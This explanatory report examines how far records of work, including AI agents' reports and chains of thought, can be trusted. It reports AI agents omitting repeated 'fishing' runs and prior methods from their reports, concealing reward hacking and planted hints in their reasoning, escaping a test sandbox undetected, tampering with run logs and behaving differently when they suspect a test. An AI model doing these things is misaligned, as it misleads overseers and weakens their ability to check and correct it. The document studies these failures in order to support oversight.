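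Raw instrument files are harder to fake for now. Laboratory equipment often stores its data in complicated formats along with its settings, and each instrument has its own kind of noise. According to *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, the AI tools of mid-2026 were unlikely to produce files that would pass even a format check. Journals could ask authors for these files, but AI may well learn to imitate them.

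Studies like these show that AI can make it easier to forge convincing records. They don't measure how many people submit forged records, because nobody counts the ones that go undetected.

### Two papers a month and a video

A research paper used to be fairly good evidence that its authors had spent months on a problem and understood it. AI has weakened that evidence, even when the paper is correct. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains how arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, has responded. There used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and arXiv's volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month.

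The cap limits how many times one person can benefit from writing careless papers, but it doesn't make those papers harder to write or easier to detect. The astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) noticed at once that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap of two submissions a month limits published science to what its volunteers have time to handle. Researchers who use AI well can honestly finish more papers than that, and even rejected submissions count toward the cap. This is a good objection because the cap treats honest and worthless papers alike. But arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

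arXiv had already tried a heavier penalty. In May, the journalist Samantha Cole (2026) reported that it would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI "slop", meaning machine-made material that only looks like rigorous science. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes doubts about whether arXiv's staff could police so many papers. If they find only a few offenders, a longer ban will have little effect.

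STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make it harder to pretend to understand a paper. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that AI can now solve important open problems for people who don't understand the problem or the solution. For the 2027 conference, authors can submit at most five papers each, under their own names. The organisers post every submission publicly, and each paper needs a video.

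In the video, an author must appear on screen and explain the main ideas for 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for the slides and editing but not for the presentation. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. But they don't have to watch it, and an author who doesn't understand a proof could read out an explanation written by AI. Live questions would be a harder test. The organisers want to avoid talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions, and a recording can't show whether a speaker can.

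Submissions rose despite the new rules. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but its public list has 1,665. If each video lasts 25 minutes and one person watches it, that comes to about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. This is a modest amount of work if the videos reveal which authors understand their papers, but the organisers call the policy an experiment.

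### What stays expensive to fake

AI also makes honest work cheaper, which reduces the temptation to forge it. Suppose a data analysis that used to cost $10,000 in staff time now costs $500 with an AI agent, and a forged one costs $100. Forging saves only $400, so a $50,000 penalty is enough to deter it even if the chance of detection is only 1%. Forging becomes most tempting where AI can write the record but can't do the work, as with the laboratory's 50 wells, where someone still has to drive out and collect the water.

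Checking is getting faster too. Xu and Yang's system usually reran a political science paper in under ten minutes. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) argues that AI can make reviewing faster and better, as well as speed up research. STOC lets its reviewers use AI, and it made submissions public partly so that they could do so without breaching confidentiality. These tools can find a wrong step in a proof because the proof is on the page, but they can't tell from the laboratory's report whether anyone visited the wells.

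Computer scientists have tried to design a record that is hard to forge. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log that developers could use to prove they had trained an AI model. The log contains copies of the model from different stages of training, the data used at each step, signatures of those data, and the training settings. A checker can redo parts of the training and compare the results with the log. The researchers wanted checking to take less work than training, and forging a valid log to take at least as much. Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed ways to forge such logs with less work. An overseer should therefore be wary of any claim that a record is hard to forge until people have seriously tried to forge it.

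Physical samples are also hard to fake, because a language model can't produce a bottle of water from a particular well. The client could have the laboratory keep a sealed bottle from each well. The client could then collect its own water from a few wells chosen at random and send both sets of samples to a second laboratory. Someone other than the first laboratory has to control the client's samples so that the first laboratory can't tamper with them. Annie Dookhan's colleague reran real samples on a machine, but Dookhan could alter them first.

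Records that outsiders hold are useful for a similar reason. A fake receipt for bottles and chemicals can have the right logo, prices and tax, but the supplier knows whether it sold the goods. The client has to ask the supplier directly, as auditors do with banks. EY's request that Wirecard transfer real money was a similar test, because forged documents could not produce the money.

Unpredictable checks can raise the chance of detection with little extra work. Suppose a survey company delivers 1,000 interviews, 200 of which it invented. The client picks five people from the list at random and calls them to ask whether the interview took place. The chance that all five interviews are real is about 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the client has a 67% chance of picking at least one invented interview. With ten calls, the chance rises to 89%. The company could list accomplices' phone numbers for the invented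 people, but it would need many accomplices because it has to hand over the list before it knows whom the client will call.

Asking the company itself for more details of the interviews would help much less, unless the client can compare the answers with something the company doesn't control. AI could invent the answers as easily as it invented the interviews.

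## Whether an AI system's own account of its work can serve as a record

Suppose a water company has an AI agent write a program that predicts tomorrow's demand from past meter readings. When the agent finishes, the company has the program, a report on how the agent built and tested it, and often the chain of thought the model wrote while working. The model produced all three, though the surrounding software may also keep a log.

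The company doesn't have to trust the agent to test the program. It can run the program on readings the agent never had and compare the predictions with what customers used. The agent's report is much weaker evidence, as is any expert's statement about their own work.

The chain of thought falls somewhere between the two. A language model produces text one piece at a time, calculating each piece from the text before it. If a problem is too long for the model to solve in one step, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. What they write on the paper is fairly good evidence of how they got the answer. But most people don't need paper to multiply 7 by 8, and if they show any working, they may have written it only for the examiner.

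| What the agent leaves | What ties it to what the agent did | How an overseer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Work product | The program predicts demand well or badly, whoever wrote it | Run it on new readings |
| Chain of thought | The model may have needed the text to reach its answer | Change the question and see whether the text reflects the change |
| Final report | Only the model's tendency to report accurately | Compare it with the log, or redo the work |

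### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a chain of thought reflects the process behind an answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. For example, they give a model a multiple-choice chemistry question, and it picks B. They ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the hint probably changed its answer. A chain of thought that justifies D with chemistry and doesn't mention the professor has left out the real reason.

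Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the researchers have to allow for that. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to each of the two remaining options on about 10. Chance probably explains about 10 of the switches to the hinted option too, which leaves about 190 that the hint caused. If the text mentions the hint in 50 of those, the model has disclosed it in about 26% of them.

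Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were usually longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them collect the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

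These models are old now, and a model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. The results show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but they provide little evidence about long tasks in which the model depends on its written working.

An overseer also seldom needs a complete explanation. The water company mainly wants to know whether the agent did something wrong, such as testing its program on the same readings it had learned from. Researchers call a model monitorable if a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect this kind of problem. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test for measuring this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Intervention tests resemble the planted hint. Process tests use problems with known solutions and check whether the model took a valid route. In outcome tests, the monitor reads the chain of thought and predicts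 something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, as one would expect if models write down more of what matters when they need the text to solve the problem.

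### Visible reasoning in newer models

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, recommended monitoring chains of thought but warned that the opportunity might not last. It could be lost if models came to need less written reasoning or gained more control over what they write.

Early evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, depending on the model. Some models noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still did not correct it. A model that can't edit its reasoning on request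 probably can't edit it to deceive an overseer either, though the study did not test that directly.

But that result depended partly on which models OpenAI had tested. Cheng (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning when it came out, but nobody knew because the test did not exist yet.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues, appeared in November 2026 and is more pessimistic. It examines how different stages of building a model affect both problems. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity could solve more without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes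 to a model's architecture had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability and calls for every leading developer to publish its figures. If the link holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because better prediction is much of what makes a model more capable.

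The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view from its own pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

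*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

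The rise from 6 minutes to 40 matters because many of the decisions that worry an overseer take very little thought. A model that can solve a competition problem without writing anything down can also decide to omit a failed test from its report without writing down that decision.

AISI also measured how well a monitor works when it sees only a model's actions, not its chain of thought. Researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the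 cases that required the most complicated actions.

These results make it harder to rely on action logs alone if chains of thought become less informative. But chains of thought can still be very useful. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and that their reasoning was transparent in those cases. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which acknowledges that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

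AISI concludes that monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A chain of thought that reveals a plan to cheat is therefore strong evidence against the agent, but the absence of such a plan is weak, and increasingly weak, evidence in its favour.

Like forensic examiners, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

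### What agents leave out of their reports

In most organisations, people will read an agent's final report long before they read its chain of thought. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows how misleading such a report can be even when it contains no plainly false statement.

Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised processors. Researchers had recently published such a method, called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, so Epoch AI could compare what they invented with what people had invented.

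Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI accounted for this and counted only the part that fell within the task. Fable 5's report claimed that its method improved performance, but it did not.

Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves some randomness, so the same method gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs it ten times and reports the best score, that score will be about 51.5 on average, and the apparent improvement of 1.5 points will be due to chance.

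Epoch AI's researchers found this out by checking the submissions against the transcripts of the models' work. Both models had recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Fable 5's report mentioned the runs only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The reports also presented the methods as new, although the models' reasoning showed that the methods built on existing ones.

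Here the working text was a much better record than the report. Tracing from the working text to the report, as an auditor would, exposed the omissions. A company that had received only the reports could still have caught the inflated scores without trusting the agent, by using more computing to train with each method a few more times. In the example above, the new scores would have averaged about 50, because the lucky run would not have recurred.

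The omissions continued in newer models. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score on the task by starting from a partial copy of SDPO, which it probably knew from its training data. It had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", but its report did not mention the method. Owen and Bye leave open how much of the models' behavior was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but the difference matters little to someone who has to rely on the report.

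### Two studies that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a different weakness. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a model for tabular data. To answer each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

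The agent did all the programming without help, but the judges gave its two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident in rejecting both. The conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agent had tested its ideas on small datasets that it had put together by hand or generated artificially. It found no effect and presented this as a real finding, although tests this small may miss an effect that exists.

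Nobody could have found this kind of mistake by reading a log, because the agent may have reported accurately what it did. Its method was poor, and only people who had worked on the same question for months recognised that. The instructions required the agent to get its drafts reviewed, and other AI models had raised many of the same objections. The agent's reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats, and in both cases it finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

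The judges knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, though newer models may do better. The added caveats still deserve attention, because a careful-sounding report can make weak work look more reliable than it is.

AI can take over some of the checking if it has access to more than the report. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses a question, runs a study and writes a paper. A reviewer from a different model family then reruns the study from its records, and the agent revises the paper. All five runs ended with a paper whose results others could recompute. Outside AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is less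 selective than a main conference. But those reviewers had read only the papers, and the papers in Epoch AI's experiment would also have looked better to someone who had read nothing else.

### Prover–verifier games

Developers can train models to produce accounts that are easy to check, instead of checking whatever accounts the models happen to produce. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. They call a solution legible if a reader can easily tell whether it is right.

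The game has three roles. A helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that look correct, and a verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be right. If the verifier gives a solution a score of *v*, the rewards are, in simplified form:

| | Solution is correct | Solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | *v* | 0 |
| Sneaky prover | 0 | *v* |

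The helpful prover gets a reward of 0.9 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.9, but might get only 0.4 for an equally correct solution that is confusing. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from both provers, labelled right or wrong, then train the provers against the new verifier, and repeat. The sneaky prover keeps producing errors that the verifier misses, and the verifier learns to catch them. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful one could learn to write in a style that the verifier scores highly whether or not the mathematics is sound.

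Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, although only the small verifier model had judged solutions during training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, it became the most accurate, but people judging its solutions in a hurry made nearly twice as many mistakes as they had before that training. The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy. Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake would be and how answers are checked. A company that can test every answer automatically would prefer the more accurate model, but one that relies on a person reading the solution may be safer with the checkable one.

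The method needs problems with known answers, at least during training. School mathematics has plenty of these, but audit opinions and open research questions do not come with known answers, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to them.

Later work has also tried to reward honesty directly. In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a model answers a question and then writes a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions. Its reward for the statement depends only on honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce its reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The design is attractive because it removes the usual reason for hiding a mistake, but during training another model has to judge whether the confession is honest, and it may be wrong.

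### Does a reward improve the work or only the account?

Kirchner's experiment is the best evidence that rewarding a readable account can improve the work. In a mathematics problem, the written solution is the work, so requiring a prover to make every step clear leaves fewer places for errors. The helpful prover became more accurate, though less so than a model trained only for accuracy. The researchers knew the right answers, so they gave the helpful prover no reward for a wrong solution, however well written.

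The strongest evidence on the other side comes from training that put pressure on the chain of thought. Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a small training run of this kind, which was not part of any product, and Cheng quotes the results. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with it in the chain of thought fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

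If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on that text probably caused the drop.

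Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had similarly found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for chains of thought that revealed cheating, it learned to keep cheating without revealing it.

Pressure on the chain of thought doesn't always do this much damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training, and after investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The amount and type of pressure probably matter, but nobody has established how much is safe.

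The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the experiments rewarded different things. Kirchner's provers were rewarded for a persuasive account only if the answer was also what their role required, which the researchers could check. A model penalized for suspicious words in its chain of thought can avoid the penalty by removing either the misconduct or the words, and removing the words is often easier. Rewarding an account should therefore improve the work when whoever gives the reward can check the account against something else. Otherwise it may only make the accounts look better, as it did in the Gujarat factories whose auditors reported readings just under the legal limit.

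*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. For example, a developer might reward a model for an accurate final report, but never for what appears in its chain of thought. The developer could then use the chain of thought to check the report, as Epoch AI's researchers did. Many of the experts thought that training for honesty could eventually become a central part of oversight, but they disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest in real use.

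Even when developers keep the chain of thought out of training, rewarding a certain kind of report may change the reasoning that comes before it, because the same model writes both. Developers who rely on the chain of thought would have to repeat tests like the planted hint with each new model, since a good result for one model may not hold for the next.

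## What changes when the expert can be copied, rerun and not punished

A researcher can ask a saved AI model the same question twice, with and without a planted hint, and the model, unlike an auditor or fingerprint examiner, will not remember the first time. Institutions developed audits, licences and second signatures for human experts, who work slowly, differ from one another and can lose their livelihoods. The table lists four ways in which AI systems differ from human experts and how each difference affects these methods.

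| Difference | What works better | What works worse |
|---|---|---|
| Models tend to make the same mistakes | Nothing | Second opinions and separation of duties |
| A saved model can repeat a task | Tests with known answers | Agreement between repeated runs, as evidence |
| AI produces more than people can read | Checking every item, with AI reviewers | Human review of every item |
| A model has no money or licence to lose | Nothing | Fines, signatures and reputation |

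### Second opinions from models that err alike

Suppose an AI agent writes 10,000 reports and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer misses 20% of the wrong reports, which leaves 200 undetected. If a second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it also misses 20% of those 200, and 40 remain (0.4% of all reports). If it instead misses 70% of them, 140 remain (1.4%). At that rate, getting down to 40 would take five extra reviewers, and probably more, because the errors that remain after each review are harder to catch.

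The 70% is realistic for AI reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the researchers knew which was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if errors were independent.

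Hossain and colleagues convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three models alone.

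Earlier and larger studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

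Human experts probably share fewer errors than AI models do, although FBI examiners did make the same mistake about Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now old.

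Asking the same model again adds even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, solutions and programs were right. The median correlation between repeated runs of one model was 1.00, and between models from different families it was about 0.6. They also calculate the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many voters:

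*ε* = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where *p* is each voter's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every voter is right 80% of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14% of the time, however many voters join.

A different model can still be worth its cost as a second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed code and documents containing 150 planted errors. The table shows how many each found in one pass.

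| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude found it** | 35 | 21 |
| **Claude missed it** | 29 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of the errors Claude had missed. Together the two models found 85 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. Song could not show that the two models together beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. An automatic program matched the findings to the errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

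Separation of duties suffers for the same reason, since two copies of one model may make the same choice without conspiring, as two clerks would have to. A human reviewer helps only if that person does not just ask a similar model. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviewers of the same scientific paper increasingly make the same points, even in reviews that a detector does not flag as AI-written, though it does not establish how much of this is due to AI.

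### Rerunning the expert and planting known answers

When repeated runs disagree on a question with a single answer, an overseer learns that at least one run is wrong. But the larger benefit of a saved model is that an overseer can mix thousands of cases with known answers into the model's real work. No fingerprint examiner is likely to complete the 916 blind comparisons needed to show a low error rate, but a model could do that many in a day. The result would apply to every copy of that version used in the same way.

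The same method can test reviewers as well as authors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and gave the papers to AI reviewers. They also gave the reviewers copies without the planted errors to measure the false alarm rate, which was below 10% for most systems. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code.

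The same models were much worse at spotting misquoted sources. Only Skepthical, a system the researchers built, was required to retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on that literature. An overseer who saw only an overall score would not know which kind of error still needed a human check.

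Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and a tester can plant only the kinds of error they think of. The test results also stop being valid when the developer updates the model, or when the test cases and their answers get into its training data.

Recent studies have measured how differently models behave when they suspect a test. In a robot-control test in *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the others. The difference could partly reflect which tasks made it suspicious. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) changed only the instructions. Adding a line that called the task a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of improper shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the previous version's rate. peralice spent only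 a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong explanation lowered its score. A test score can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

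One partial remedy is to use real past jobs whose answers are now known, sent to the model in the same form as its other work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes tests that look suspicious because the setting is unrealistic from tests that look suspicious because of the task itself. Testers can make the setting more realistic, but a rare, high-stakes decision may still look like a test because it is implausible that anyone would give it to a model. Routine work such as data analysis should be easier to test.

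### More work than people can read

Suppose an organisation's AI agents produce 1,000 analyses a week, of which 100 are wrong, and its one human reviewer has time to check 20. If she picks the 20 at random and catches 80% of the errors in them, she will find one or two of the 100 errors each week.

An AI reviewer can read all 1,000 analyses. Even if it misses 40% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the sound ones, it will flag 60 wrong analyses and 45 sound ones. If the human reviewer then picks her 20 from those 105, she will find about nine errors. In this example, a mediocre check of everything followed by a good check of 20 flagged analyses finds far more errors than a good check of 20 drawn from all 1,000.

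The 895 analyses that the AI reviewer passed still contain 40 errors. The human reviewer should spend some of her time checking a random sample of these analyses, because otherwise nobody will notice if the AI reviewer regularly misses the same kind of mistake. Sampling also gives her a more representative view of the agents' ordinary work, which matters if supervisors learn a field partly through reviewing, as yondonfu argues.

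### Penalties for people instead of models

A fine cannot deter a model, because a model has no money. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that cheats, but this is more like a repair than a punishment, and nobody can rely on the threat of either to keep a model honest. The penalty therefore has to fall on the people who build or use the model.

Users know what the work is for and can decide how much checking it needs. Someone whose name is on the result also has a reason to look closely. Song used AI to draft and check much of the paper on second reviewers, and takes full responsibility for it. An audit of the records found that 92% of the findings in one batch of reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not confirm that a model had really produced them, and left the batch out.

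An employee who has to sign 1,000 analyses a week cannot have read them, so the signature is worth as little as the stamps on the Hyatt Regency's shop drawings. It would be more useful to hold that employee responsible for something an outsider can verify, such as whether the agreed tests ran and whether the organisation kept the logs.

Developers are better placed to measure a model's faults than a licensing board is to measure an engineer's, and they can correct every copy at once, whereas striking off one engineer does nothing to improve the others. Copying also makes damages hard to collect, because one fault could harm thousands of customers in the same week and the total could be more than the developer can pay.

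Liability also works only if someone discovers the error. The credence-goods experiment avoided this problem, but in real life a customer who cannot judge the work may never bring a case. Holding developers and users liable gives them a reason to pay for good checks, but it can't replace them.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he wrote no conventional paper to accompany it. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

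According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked four things.

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In words, the formal version is that if the function is zero at a number *s*, and *s* is not one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. This takes only a few lines, and experts had examined them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.
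2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the published version.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

A checking program of this kind, called a kernel, is small because it only has to apply the rules of logic one step at a time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists a run by one independent kernel that took less than 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports the same result from that kernel on different computers. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, but readers don't have to trust its report, because anyone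 with enough computing power can repeat the checks.

People can accept the proof without trusting Claude or Alpöge, or being able to punish either of them. The proof would be valid even if the model had been trying to deceive people. Errors that AI models share don't matter either, because the kernels that check the proof are ordinary programs. People still have to trust the few lines of the statement, the kernels and the computers that run them.

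They do not get an explanation. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, but its 265-page draft still depends on thirteen statements it does not prove. A human-written proof is much harder to check. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared the same day, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

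A policy recommendation can't be checked mechanically, the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to lower its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and the system recommends doing so. Officials can compare its accident figures with police records and rerun its calculations. But they can test its forecast of injuries only after the change, and even then they won't know how many people would have been hurt under the old limit. The decision also depends on how many minutes of drivers' time a prevented injury is worth, which is a question of values on which residents may reasonably disagree.

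Several models might all recommend the lower limit, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they relied on the same studies and assumptions. The city can take less on trust by making the system state its sources, forecasts and value judgments separately. Officials can then check the sources right away and the forecasts later, and leave the value judgments to elected politicians.

### A review plan for one data analysis

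Most professional work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a policy. Suppose a health service asks an AI agent whether text reminders reduce missed appointments. The agent analyses 40,000 appointments at 12 clinics and reports that patients missed 14% of appointments with a reminder and 18% of those without. The service could check this result as follows.

| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
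|---|---|---|
| Before the work, write down the question, the outcome and which records to exclude | An agent that tries many comparisons and reports the best | A badly chosen outcome |
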